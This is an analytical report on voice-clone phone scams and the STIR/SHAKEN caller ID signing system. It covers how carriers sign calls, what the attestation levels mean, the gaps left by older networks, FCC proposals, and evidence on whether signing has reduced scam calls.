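When *p* is small, nearly everyone surveyed belongs to the second group, so *f* largely determines the result. Real recipients are too few for their mistakes to offset this. If all 10 in the example had failed to notice the clone, the reported figure would fall by only one percentage point. Surveying 12,000 people instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

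A few careless answers could not turn a true share of 1% into Hiya's 25%, however. About 24% of the people who had received no deepfake call would have to answer wrongly, or about 17% if the true share were 10%. A loosely worded question might produce that many wrong answers, since most people have had some odd call that they could later decide was a deepfake. The true share may be well above 1%, but Hiya's survey can't show whether it is.

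Gallup's survey is a better guide, although its question was broader. Respondents said that 12% of the scams that had cost their households money included AI or a deepfake. They had more reason to think about a loss than about a passing call, but they still had to judge for themselves whether AI was involved, and "AI" could mean a fake photograph or a chatbot as well as a voice. Only 472 respondents reported a loss, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. A coalition that includes banks, AT&T and Meta paid for the research.

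### What is known about individual cases

News reports often treat a victim's impression of the voice as proof of cloning. Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026) describes how Deborah Del Mastro heard what sounded like her terrified daughter and spent five hours caught up in a fake kidnapping. The headline attributes the voice to AI, and so does *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), published later the same month.

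If a mother recognises her child's voice on a scam call, that is good evidence that the voice was convincing, but it doesn't show how the voice was produced. Establishing that would take a recording for experts to analyse, files from the scammer's computer or a confession. Before cloning existed, scammers could stage a kidnapping by having an accomplice scream or sob, and a frightened parent might take the voice for their child's.

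One of Hiya's respondents described a similar call to a 90-year-old woman, in which a caller with her grandson's voice said he was in jail. The family didn't pay, but for months she refused to answer the phone unless someone was with her. Hiya presents the call as a deepfake, though the published account doesn't say how the family knew.

There is firmer evidence for the best-known company case, but it involved a video meeting rather than an ordinary phone call. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after meeting with what appeared to be senior colleagues. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Caller ID checks would not have applied to the meeting itself.

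The FBI lists public alerts from May and December 2025 about criminals who impersonated senior US officials in messages. The May alert described AI-generated voice messages as well as texts. The strongest evidence about the audio comes from the fake Biden message, because investigators found the person who made it, but that message was meant to influence voters rather than take their money.

### What a cloned voice changes

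Voice cloning barely lowers the cost of a family-emergency scam, because the gang still has to pay callers, couriers and money launderers. Replacing the callers with software could save more, but any convincing artificial voice would work, whether or not it was cloned.

The effect on targeting is probably greater. A caller with an unfamiliar voice relies on the victim not noticing, so the trick works best on a grandparent who rarely hears from the grandson or doesn't hear well. A good clone lets the scammer try the same trick on a parent, a spouse or a colleague. The FBI reports that distress scams are already spreading to other relatives and close friends. But the scammer must first find a recording of someone and work out who would pay to help them, which takes more effort than dialling a long list of numbers, at least until software does that research.

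A clone also makes the story more credible when a victim might otherwise doubt it. A human impostor has to explain why the grandson sounds strange, perhaps by blaming a broken nose or a bad line. A scammer with a good clone doesn't need an excuse, and the victim hears what feels like direct evidence that the story is true.

Most of the largest frauds don't depend on a familiar voice. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, according to the FBI, and typically begins with a text, a social media contact, an advertisement or a dating app. Tech support fraud cost another $2.1 billion, and the victim doesn't know what the supposed technician should sound like. People usually don't know the voices of staff at their bank's fraud department or a tax office either. In Gallup's survey, scammers most often posed as tech support workers, bank employees, people in government,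 politics or law enforcement, and financial advisers.

Even a perfect voice-clone detector would therefore miss most of this fraud. Measures that block the scammer's call or the payment could work whether the scammer uses a cloned voice or their own.

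## What does a signed caller ID prove about a call?

A valid STIR/SHAKEN signature proves which carrier signed a call and that nobody has since changed the signed details. The carrier may also claim that the caller has a right to the displayed number, but the signature doesn't prove that claim or show whether the caller is honest. A scammer who uses a real number can therefore make a properly signed call with the highest attestation, even in a cloned voice.

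### How carriers sign and check a call

STIR/SHAKEN combines two sets of standards. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, developed STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited), a general method for signing caller ID. Two telecoms industry bodies then wrote SHAKEN, which specifies how carriers should apply STIR.

Suppose someone in Boston rings a number in Springfield, and every link on the route uses internet technology. Signing and checking the call takes five steps:

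1. The originating carrier creates a token, a short piece of data called a PASSporT. It contains the calling number, the called number, the time, and an attestation of A, B or C.
2. The carrier calculates a signature from the token and its private key, a secret number that no other company should have.
3. It puts the token and signature in the "Identity" header, a field in the message that sets up the call. It adds the web address of its certificate, which names the carrier and contains a public key matching the private one.
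4. The carriers in between pass the header along unchanged.
5. The terminating carrier downloads the certificate and checks that an approved authority issued it. It then uses the public key to check the signature, and compares the token with the call it has received.

The calculations in steps 2 and 5 have this form:

signature = Sign(private key, token)

valid or invalid = Verify(public key, token, signature)

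Anyone can run the check, but only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes it. If a company on the route changed a digit of the number in the token, the check would fail, and if it changed the number on the call instead, the call would no longer match the token. The token also includes the called number and the time, which stop a scammer from reusing a genuine token on another call. A token for a noon call to Springfield, for example, doesn't match a call to Worcester an hour later.

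The token is signed, though official descriptions often wrongly call it encrypted. In its May 2026 proposals, the FCC writes of carriers "encrypting" the call's details and of the terminating carrier using a public key to "decrypt" them. Encryption is meant to hide a message, which it can't do if anyone can download the key to decrypt it. Adei and colleagues describe the PASSporT more accurately as a signed JSON Web Token, a common format for passing data between computers. The format converts the text into a compact code that looks scrambled, but anyone can convert it back without a key. In a footnote to its 2024 order on call signing, the FCC itself correctly explains that the certificate is used to verify the signature.

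In *Spoofing Against Spoofing*, Wang, Delavar and colleagues (2023) argue that STIR/SHAKEN authenticates the carrier rather than the caller ID, and that only the carrier's assertion connects the caller to the number. They are right about what the cryptography can establish. But a carrier that assigned the number to the customer has good grounds for that assertion, so the value of a signature depends on who is allowed to sign and what they check first.

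### Who allows a carrier to sign?

An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the policies for issuing certificates, and a company called iconectiv applies them as the Policy Administrator. Iconectiv gives each eligible carrier a permit, known as a service provider code token, which the carrier takes to one of 11 approved certification authorities to get a certificate. Certificates expire, so the carrier has to present its permit again from time to time.

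The requirements for a permit to sign calls are mostly paperwork. A carrier needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code, and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database certifying that it signs calls or follows the FCC's robocall rules. In the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025), staff counted 105 filings, only about 1% of the database, that claimed the carrier couldn't get a permit. Many of those filings didn't fully explain why.

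In its May 2026 proposals, the FCC complains that nobody checks whether an applicant is a legitimate company. Carriers also rarely lose their permits. The Governance Authority told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently withdrawn permits only from carriers that failed to pay their fees or supply revenue data. It had withdrawn others after the FCC acted against the carriers, and had persuaded some carriers to correct their signing.

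The FCC knew of no certification authority that the Governance Authority had suspended or removed. FCC staff had heard that a few certification authorities issue an unusually large share of the certificates behind improperly signed calls, but the FCC called this evidence anecdotal and asked for more. Certification authorities earn fees from the carriers they certify, and the Governance Authority has no conflict-of-interest policy for certification authorities that are also carriers or share an owner with one.

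The FCC has proposed that the Governance Authority vet applicants before issuing permits, collect information from the Industry Traceback Group and call analytics companies, and report on its enforcement every quarter. These changes would make it harder for a dishonest carrier to keep signing calls, but they would do less to stop dishonest customers from calling through a legitimate carrier.

Carriers can hire another company to do the technical work of signing. Under a rule that took effect in September 2025, according to the GAO's *Federal Communications Commission*, the carrier must choose the attestation itself, and the call must carry the carrier's own certificate. Before then, some carriers left the whole job to a company further along the route, whose name then appeared on calls from customers it had never dealt with.

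### What A, B and C mean

The SHAKEN standard bases the attestation on three conditions:

| Attestation | The carrier put the call onto the internet-based phone network | It has a direct relationship with its customer and can identify them | It has verified the customer's link to the displayed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Usually no | No | No |

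C is for a carrier with no relationship to the caller, such as one that brings in calls from abroad. The standard also allows it when a carrier can't meet the conditions for A or B.

Neither B nor C means that the number is false. Convo, which provides a video relay service for deaf callers, told the FCC it was concerned that its users' calls might receive a C and that other carriers might then block them or mark them as spam. A terminating carrier that treated every C as fraud would block calls from some people who depend on such services.

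The condition in the last column causes the most trouble. The standard doesn't define adequate verification of a customer's right to a number. Under the standard, "it is up to service provider policy to decide". In the fake Biden message case, Lingo Telecom gave an A-level attestation to 3,978 calls that displayed a number the caller had no right to use. According to the FCC, Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to the numbers it used.

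The FCC now proposes to rule out such general promises. A carrier could give an A attestation if it had assigned the number to the customer, or in some cases if the customer presented a certificate from the carrier that had. The FCC believes vague criteria explain many wrong attestations, though it also blames carriers that knowingly help robocallers. Clearer rules would help careless carriers and make it easier to punish dishonest ones.

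### Three scam calls

Suppose a caller in an overseas scam centre displays the number of a Boston bank. The foreign carrier doesn't sign the call, which enters the United States through a gateway carrier. Since June 2023, FCC rules have required gateway carriers to sign unsigned internet calls that display a US number. The gateway carrier knows which foreign company sent the call but nothing about the caller, so it signs the call with a C-level attestation.

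The terminating carrier verifies the signature and learns where the call entered the country, but the bank's number is still false. If the carrier's software reported that the signature was valid but left out the C attestation, the result would be misleading. The C is a reason to look harder at a call that appears to come from a local bank, and it gives investigators the name of the gateway.

The same scammer might instead buy service from an American internet calling firm. That firm would be the originating carrier, and if it had identified its customer, it could properly give the call a B. It couldn't give an A, because the customer has no right to the bank's number. Carriers often give higher attestations than they should, but the standard handles this call correctly.

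A scammer opens an account with an internet calling firm under the name of a small debt-advice company. The firm checks the company's registration, rents it a number with a Massachusetts area code and carries its calls. Because the firm knows its customer, assigned the number and puts the calls onto the network, it should give them an A attestation. The caller can still pose as a court official or a bank's fraud department, because attestation doesn't cover the purpose of the call.

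Carriers are supposed to catch this scammer under know-your-customer rules, but those rules are separate from the duty to sign calls. The FCC proposes to bar carriers that haven't met them from giving a call an A or B attestation. Even then, a front company with genuine documents might pass the checks. The signature would still help after a complaint because it identifies the carrier that has the scammer's account details, so an investigator could go straight to that carrier instead of tracing the call back carrier by carrier.

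**A cloned voice on a real mobile.** In the third call, a scammer with an ordinary mobile contract rings a grandmother and uses software to speak in her grandson's voice. He says he has broken his phone and borrowed this one. Wang and colleagues explain that a mobile network identifies the caller's number from the SIM card, so an ordinary user has little chance of changing it. The carrier knows its customer and the number on the contract, so it correctly gives the call an A.

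The originating carrier creates the token while setting up the call, before anyone has spoken. The signature doesn't cover the conversation, which travels separately. The call would get the same A-level attestation whether the speaker was the real grandson, a human mimic, or software that switched voices halfway through. A prepaid SIM bought with cash would make the customer's identity less certain, and the standard doesn't specify how much a carrier must know about its customers.

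SIM boxes can exploit the same rule. Each call displays the number of the SIM card it passes through, so the mobile carrier would see a customer using their assigned number and would probably give the call an A, though the person talking might be thousands of miles away.

An A is most useful when the person answering already trusts the number. If the grandmother's phone showed her grandson's usual number and the A was correct, the call would almost certainly have come from his line. A scammer would need to steal his phone or take over his number, for example by getting his carrier to move it to a new SIM card. If the number is unfamiliar, an A shows only that some customer has it, which is true of nearly every working number in the country.

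### Where the signature gets lost or says too little

Older links between carriers remove the token altogether, and federal rules only partly make up for this. An intermediate carrier must sign any unsigned internet call it receives directly from the originating carrier, but nobody has to replace a signature that an older link removes later in the route. A replacement would also contain less information, since an intermediate carrier doesn't know the caller and could properly give only a C.

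In its April 2025 proposals on older networks, the FCC cites an estimate that up to 57% of calls that may have been signed at the start arrive unsigned. This is an upper limit because some of those calls may never have been signed. The FCC is also concerned that some carriers deliberately send calls over older links to stay anonymous, since those links remove the carrier's name along with the rest of the token.

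The signature on a foreign call may arrive intact but contain little useful information. Suppose the Boston bank employs a call centre in Manila, which legitimately displays the bank's number. Its calls could enter through the same gateway as the scammer's and receive the same C attestation, which then can't be used to tell them apart. Extending signing to the caller's own country would help, but only the United States, Canada and France had made it mandatory when Adei and colleagues wrote in 2025. Countries would also have to accept one another's certificates, and Wang and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that all other countries would trust the authorities that issue American ones.

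The FCC describes a "knowledge gap" in domestic calls. A medical practice might rent its number from one carrier but make its outgoing calls through another that charges less. The second carrier signs the calls but didn't assign the number, so under the ordinary rules the calls get a B, even though the practice has every right to use the number.

Resellers cause a similar problem. A reseller buys phone service wholesale and sells it under its own name, sometimes to another reseller. The carrier that puts the calls onto the network may know only the first reseller, not the caller. Resellers that don't control the necessary equipment are exempt from signing. The FCC had considered ending this exemption but now accepts that a company can't install signing software on a network it doesn't control.

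A scammer can get a better attestation than a legitimate business. Someone who rents one number and makes every call through the same carrier is easy to attest, but a hospital with several carriers, a shared main number and an outside call centre is harder. This puts pressure on carriers to give business customers an A attestation without proper evidence, because a lower one might get the customers' calls blocked.

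### Proving the right to a number

A delegate certificate lets the carrier that assigned a number confirm that its customer may use it, even when another company carries the calls. The medical practice would get a certificate for its number from the first carrier and present it to the second. The second carrier could check the certificate cryptographically and then give the call an A attestation without relying on the practice's own claim to the number.

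Delegate certificates already have a published standard, but in 2024 the FCC declined to make carriers accept them because it had too little evidence on the costs and benefits. In May 2026 it proposed to recognise a certificate as valid proof when a reseller presents it for a number the reseller has assigned to a customer. It also asked whether to let businesses like the practice use the certificates, whether to make acceptance compulsory, and how many companies already use them. A delegate certificate would correct the practice's undeserved B rating, but a scammer who rented a number could get one too.

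For calls through resellers, the FCC proposes that the company dealing directly with the caller choose the attestation. TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted* explains that a reseller could have the originating carrier sign with the reseller's own certificate. The title says the rules were adopted, but the FCC had only put them out for comment. The reseller is the company most likely to know the caller, and its name would appear in the call's signature. A corrupt reseller could still give its own customers an A attestation, but investigators would know to start with that reseller.

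### Sending the token by another route

For calls that cross older equipment, the industry has developed ways to send the token separately over the internet, known as out-of-band signing. Before passing a call to an older link, a carrier uploads the token to a database under the calling and called numbers. When the call reaches a carrier with modern equipment, that carrier uses the two numbers to retrieve the token and puts it back on the call.

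One version uses a network of databases that copy every token to one another, so a carrier can retrieve it from whichever database it uses. In another version, each pair of neighbouring carriers agrees on a single database. This exposes the data to fewer companies, but the token is lost unless every carrier with an older link on the route takes part. An "in-band" method fits some of the information into the older network's own signals and relies on contracts between neighbouring carriers to establish trust. GCI, an Alaskan phone company, told the FCC that this method couldn't work in many remote exchanges because their equipment was too old even for SS7.

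The shared databases make the token's lack of encryption a more serious problem. On an ordinary call, the carriers that can read the token already know who is calling whom. Adei and colleagues point out that the out-of-band system would copy those details, unencrypted, to companies with no part in the call. A list of someone's calls can reveal an illness or a legal problem, even without the content of the conversations. Adei and colleagues also found no adequate way to check that a carrier requesting a token had a legitimate reason, or to ensure that every copy was deleted on time.

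NTCA, which represents rural phone companies, answered similar criticism by arguing that the standard already addressed the privacy risks. Adei and colleagues' objection seems stronger, at least for the version that copies every token across the country. They propose an alternative, Sidecar, which encrypts the records so that only carriers handling the call can find and read them. In tests, their prototype added a fraction of a second to call connection time. Phone companies could therefore have both privacy and signatures in principle, but Sidecar is a research system and the industry standards are already in use.

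A properly signed call will also appear unsigned if a carrier looks for the token before the database has received it. Critics warn of replay attacks, in which someone reuses a genuine token to make a false call look authentic. The method can only restore what the originating carrier wrote, so an A given by mistake would arrive unchanged.

### Ringing the number back

In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed Caller ID Verification, a system that needs no certificates and doesn't rely on the carrier to vouch for the number. It automates the usual advice to hang up and call the bank back. When a call arrives, the recipient's phone puts it on hold and contacts the displayed number with a random four-digit code. If the caller has that number, their phone receives the code and returns it over the original call. The recipient's phone then rings and shows the number as verified.

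A caller who had spoofed the number wouldn't receive the four-digit code sent to that number, and would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. In the fastest version, the recipient's phone sends the code by making a missed call, which costs nothing, with its caller ID spoofed to show the four digits.

The researchers built working versions of the check for internet phones, landlines and mobiles, without help from any phone company. The fastest version, between two internet phones, added about 4.7 seconds to a call. The check took about 13 seconds between landlines and 20 between mobiles, mostly because they had to work around the limits of existing devices. They expected it to run faster inside the phone network.

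Adoption is the harder problem. The check starts only if the caller's phone signals that it supports the system, and a scammer would not send the signal. The call would still go through without a "verified" mark, like calls from everyone else who hadn't installed the software. A missing mark would be a useful warning only once most genuine callers had the mark. Even then, scammers using rented numbers or real mobiles would still pass the check.

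The idea later became an internet draft, an early proposal for a technical standard. TransNexus' *Comments on FCC proposed rules for non-IP SHAKEN* lists one person who urged the FCC to consider it, but the FCC's May 2026 proposals still build on signatures.

### The unfinished rule for older networks

Congress allowed for older equipment when it passed the TRACED Act. Carriers had to start signing calls on their internet-based networks by June 2021, but those that relied on older technology received an extension until a suitable method was developed and "reasonably available". In the meantime, FCC rules require them either to upgrade or to take part in industry efforts to develop one.

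In April 2025 the FCC proposed to end the extension. It tentatively concluded that the in-band method and the version with shared databases were ready, and that carriers should have to adopt at least one of them or replace their older equipment. Cloud Communications' *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* reports a proposed deadline of two years.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. One supplier told the FCC that the gateway devices some carriers would need cost between $1,000 and $40,000 each. USTelecom, a trade association whose members include large phone companies, said one member might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Both had a stake in the estimates, but the figures don't necessarily conflict, since a small rural company might need only one device, while a national one might have to modify nearly every older switch it owns.

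TransNexus, a seller of out-of-band software and a participant in the dispute, summarises it in *Reply comments on FCC proposed rules for non-IP SHAKEN*. USTelecom and CTIA, the wireless industry's association, opposed the mandate, and CTIA argued that it would delay the replacement of old networks. Verizon said that legal and regulatory obstacles impeded replacement in eight of the ten jurisdictions where it is the traditional local phone company, and that it would need much longer than two years. WTA, a group of rural carriers, supported the mandate if companies could ask for more time. TransNexus argued that the law requires the FCC to mandate signatures on older networks and gives it no power to order their replacement.

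The objection to paying for a temporary fix is weaker because the replacement has no firm date. Verizon's own evidence suggests that older links will remain for years and that calls will keep losing their signatures during that time. Rural carriers also want the networks replaced but say they can't bear a disproportionate share of the cost, according to Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs*.

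The extension was still in force in December 2025, and in May 2026 the FCC still described its plan for older networks as a proposal. A carrier could therefore comply with the rules by helping to look for a solution while its equipment kept removing signatures from calls.

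## Has caller ID signing reduced scam calls in the United States?

American carriers have had to sign calls on their internet-based networks since June 2021, but it isn't clear from the published figures whether this has reduced scam calls. Complaints about false caller ID fell by almost half between 2020 and 2024. Signing may have contributed, but other defences were introduced at the same time, and scammers can rent real numbers instead of displaying false ones. Many calls still arrive without a signature, and some carriers give an A attestation to callers who have no right to the number.

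### What the FCC chose to measure

The TRACED Act requires the FCC to assess the "efficacy" of call signing every three years, and to revise or replace the system if that would serve the public. Efficacy could mean that signing gives the receiving carrier reliable information about a number, or that it reduces illegal calls. If every scammer rented numbers instead of spoofing them, the system would meet only the first definition, because it would authenticate every number correctly while people got just as many scam calls.

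In its first report, in December 2022, the FCC assessed only how well signing authenticates caller ID. It explained why in an August 2025 request for comments, printed alongside the FCC's *Information Collection Being Reviewed by the Federal Communications Commission* (2025). Staff had considered judging the system by its effect on illegally spoofed robocalls, or on all illegal robocalls, but decided this would be unfair because signing is only one of several measures against them. They found signing "tremendously successful" at authenticating caller ID for carriers that had adopted it, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2023), a law firm's summary. They thought it premature to revise or replace the system.

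The staff had a point, since a rise in scam calls from genuine numbers wouldn't mean the technology was faulty. But Congress can't determine from a test of authentication how many illegal calls the system has prevented, or learn much about unsigned calls from praise for the carriers that had adopted signing. The FCC (2024) later summarised the 2022 finding more cautiously, saying that signing works as designed but that its benefits depend on carriers applying the standards properly.

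Before its second report, the FCC asked whether to keep the narrow test. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* lists 13 filers who responded. Eight said older equipment was undermining the system, and five complained about improper A attestations. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance (2025), two trade groups, urged the FCC to consider the effect on illegal calls as well. They wanted carriers to report how many calls arrive with valid signatures and what happens to those calls. They also requested faster replacement of older networks, which would benefit their members, but the reporting rule would be useful whatever the FCC decided about those networks. Most current figures come from companies that sell related products.

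The second report came out in December 2025, according to STI-GA's *Federal Legislation*, the Governance Authority's list of official documents. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which contains its May 2026 proposals, cites the report as acknowledging that carriers give calls improper attestations. It also cites the report as saying that these contribute to mistakes about which calls to block or label as spam, because carriers use attestations in their call analytics. An undeserved A attestation fails even the narrow test of 2022, because a carrier has vouched for a number without good grounds.

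### How many calls arrive signed?

In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), the highest share the company had seen since it began publishing monthly figures in April 2021. The data cover calls from other carriers to hundreds of carriers that use its signing and robocall-prevention software.

Signing coverage has risen unevenly. TransNexus put it at 24% in October 2022. It later rose, but began to fall in October 2024 and was down to 40.4% by the following summer, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025* (TransNexus, 2025). *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (TransNexus, 2025) recorded an 18-month low of 38.0%, after which coverage recovered.

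The fall is surprising because the number of carriers authorised to sign calls was growing, and reached a record 1,606 in June 2025. Like the FCC, TransNexus suspects that some carriers deliberately used older links to stay anonymous, though it sells out-of-band software and so has an interest in this explanation. Evasion doesn't easily explain why coverage then rose by almost 17 percentage points in 11 months, while the older links remained in use. Some of the fall and later rise may reflect changes in which carriers use TransNexus's software and how calls reach those carriers.

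INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance describe the 24% as the share of signed calls that arrived with their signatures intact, but the TransNexus filing they cite gives it as a share of all calls received. The 45.2% of calls that arrived unsigned in August 2026 is not a measure of how many signatures older equipment removed, because it includes calls that were never signed.

TNS, which sells call-screening services to carriers, reports that the seven largest carriers signed 85% of the calls they exchanged with one another in 2025, while only 17.5% of calls among smaller carriers were signed. Of the signed calls among the seven largest, 93% had an A, the highest attestation level. TNS (2026) bases its research on more than 1.9 billion call events a day across over 150 carriers.

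The largest carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, often connect to one another entirely over internet links. Smaller carriers more often have to send calls through older equipment, and a TNS executive said in the company's February 2026 announcement that they face "a fundamentally different financial calculus". But the large carriers also seem to have stopped improving, since TNS (2024) had already reported 85% for them in 2023.

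None of these percentages describes the whole country. TransNexus sees only calls to its own customers, and the two TNS figures leave out calls between a large carrier and a small one. The figure for small carriers may matter more for fraud than their share of traffic suggests, because scammers who want to avoid a signature can choose their carrier.

### How often is an A wrong?

Each month TransNexus identifies the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they sign. In August 2026 these carriers gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, a C to 27% and a B to very few. The A share was 89.4% in September 2025 and 83.7% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026). The ten carriers can change each month, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that any carrier became more honest.

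Many of the A attestations in such figures may be correct, although critics of the system often quote the figures as evidence of false attestation. Some robocalls are lawful, and an illegal robocaller with a rented number can qualify for an A. Numeracle told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls have an A. That figure shows that an A does not guarantee good conduct, but it likewise does not measure how often carriers break the attestation rules.

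Calls are better evidence when the caller clearly had no right to use the number displayed. The American Bankers Association and other groups told the FCC about 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. The As were wrong, but some of the Bs may have been correct.

TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A attestation to about 8% of calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave one to 57%. No customer can legitimately have an invalid number, and checking for one is simple, so a carrier that gives such a call an A is either careless or dishonest.

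Spoofed calls with an A attestation look rarer in the industry's traces than in the banks' figures. According to TransNexus' summary, about 75 traces in 2025 involved a spoofed number with an A, compared with about 5,000 traces of all kinds in 2024. About 45 involved spoofed, A-attested calls from a hacked calling platform, where the carrier may have thought it was serving its usual customer. The two sources don't necessarily conflict, because the banks examined only calls that spoofed well-known organisations, while the traceback group also follows calls from rented numbers, where an A may be correct.

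Carriers can also set an attestation too low. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, gave the FCC evidence that some carriers do this when they want a call to attract less scrutiny. Although a C attestation is supposed to be a warning, it also lets a carrier avoid vouching for the caller. The Governance Authority refined its definition of improper attestation in 2025 (STI-GA, *2025 STIGA Public Report*, 2026). The clearer definition will help only if carriers that ignore it lose their permission to sign.

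### What would happen if carriers blocked every C?

Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls in the August 2026 figures, although "all calls" may mean all signed calls. They made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. A call with a C was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A. But if a carrier blocked all calls with a C, 922 of every thousand blocked calls would not be robocalls.

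The table applies those rates to 10,000 calls arriving at TransNexus' customers.

| Attestation | Calls | Robocalls | Other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 54 | 3,326 |
| B | 570 | 22 | 548 |
| C | 800 | 62 | 738 |

Blocking every call signed with a C would stop 62 of these 138 robocalls, or about 45%, but the 54 signed with an A would still get through. The "other calls" could include calls from a relative abroad or a bank's overseas call centre, as well as calls from live scammers, which aren't counted as robocalls. Some of the robocalls would be lawful.

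The three rows add up to 47.5% of calls, but TransNexus reports that 54.8% arrived signed and doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps some signatures failed the check, or the software couldn't read the attestation. The missing 7.3% could change the totals in the table, but not the result for C calls.

Attestation is more useful as one clue among several. Analytics software can combine clues by using odds, the chance that a call is a robocall divided by the chance that it isn't:

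new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often robocalls have a particular attestation divided by how often other calls have it. If the 3.2% refers to signed calls, the August figures give a ratio of about 2.6 for a C and 0.5 for an A. If the software has already put the chance of a robocall at 50% based on the call's pattern, a C would raise it to about 72% and an A would lower it to about 33%. This assumes that the pattern and the attestation are independent clues, which is only roughly true, but it shows how a weak signal can help settle a doubtful case.

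The name of the signing carrier may be a better indicator of a robocall than the attestation. Among the ten carriers with the highest robocall shares in August, 69% of C calls were robocalls, so if only those carriers' C calls were blocked, 310 of every thousand blocked calls would not be robocalls. The result looks better than it should because TransNexus chose the carriers using the same month's robocalls, and a blocklist based on August might work less well in September.

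Illegal calls seem to come from a small group of carriers. ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 for 90%. ZipDX and TransNexus both recommend that terminating carriers judge calls by the signer's reputation. Even a signature with an undeserved A-level attestation can help them do this, provided that the certificate belongs to the carrier responsible.

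### Did complaints and robocalls fall?

The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) gives five years of complaints about unwanted calls. The three largest categories are:

| Year | False caller ID | Autodialled, recorded or artificial-voice calls, and junk faxes | Sales calls covered by Do Not Call rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
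| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

Complaints about false caller ID fell by 46% between 2020 and 2024, compared with 14% for robocall complaints and 21% for Do Not Call complaints. In 2024 the other two categories rose again, while complaints about false caller ID kept falling. This is the best evidence in the official figures that signing has made a difference, because complaints would be expected to follow this pattern if spoofing had become less useful and callers had switched to real numbers.

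But the figures count allegations, and most people can't tell whether a number is spoofed. Someone who calls back a scammer's rented number and finds it disconnected might reasonably report it as spoofed. One complaint can also count in up to three categories. And if scammers did switch to real numbers, they may have made just as many calls as before.

Complaints to the FTC are less encouraging for recent years. Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026) reports 2.6 million Do Not Call complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, more than the year before. Most were about illegal robocalls. Robocall complaints were still far below their peak in the 2017 fiscal year, but that peak came more than three years before signing became compulsory, so something else must have started the decline.

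Estimates of robocall volume show no large, lasting fall. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received almost 4.9 billion robocalls in October 2024, up 6.5% from a year earlier, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Takes Aim at Third Parties in the STIR/SHAKEN Caller ID Framework*. Its estimate for April 2026 was 4.2 billion, or about 13 per person. The Congressional Research Service, which reports the later figure, says volumes often drop after a new countermeasure and rebound once robocallers find a way around it. These totals include lawful robocalls, and two months don't establish a trend.

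Reported losses to imposter scams rose while complaints about caller ID fell, although many of those scams began online or by text. Scammers could also take more money and draw fewer complaints by making fewer, better-targeted calls.

### Why these trends can't isolate signing

Estimating the effect of signing requires knowing how many scam calls Americans would have received without it. The FCC left no comparable group of phone users outside the system. It also introduced signing alongside other defences, including wider call blocking, the Robocall Mitigation Database and stricter duties on carriers to vet their customers. Any of these could have reduced complaints, and people may also have stopped answering unknown numbers or filing complaints.

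The rules took effect in stages, which offers one possible test. Large carriers had to start signing in June 2021, small carriers without their own network equipment in June 2022, and small carriers with their own equipment in June 2023. The FCC moved up the deadline for small carriers without equipment because it thought they were a likely source of illegal robocalls. If signing itself deterred these calls, the number traced to each group should have fallen soon after that group's deadline. Scammers who moved from one group of carriers to another would complicate this test.

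Most academic research hasn't measured how many scam calls signatures prevent. Wang and colleagues, and Adei and colleagues, studied what signatures can prove and how networks lose them. The 100,000 bait numbers that Altwlkany and colleagues set up come closer to an independent count, since they don't depend on complaints or on one vendor's customers. But nine months of calls is too short a record to compare the years before and after signing began. Running a network of bait numbers for several years and recording each call's signature would give much better evidence than vendors' monthly figures.

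### Does signing help other defences?

Supporters of signing can reasonably argue that its main benefit is indirect, through traceback and call analytics.

TransNexus reports that in 65% of the industry's traces in 2025, investigators found that the originating carrier had signed the call. The Voice on the Net Coalition, which represents internet calling companies, suggested starting traces with the carrier that signed the call, which could save several rounds of questions.

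Not every signature would lead to the right company. In about 1,000 traces, a carrier further along the route had improperly given the call an A or B attestation. In some cases the signing carrier didn't appear in the call's path, and a few carriers signed with certificates that the authorities had revoked. Tracing calls faster prevents further calls only if someone then cuts the caller off.

The benefit to call analytics is harder to measure, and Numeracle told the FCC that analytics programs frequently don't use signing data. There is little reason to use it when so many calls are unsigned. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus still considered a signed share of 43.5% too low for signatures to be effective in deciding how to treat calls. The share was higher in August 2026, but nearly half of calls still arrived without a signature.

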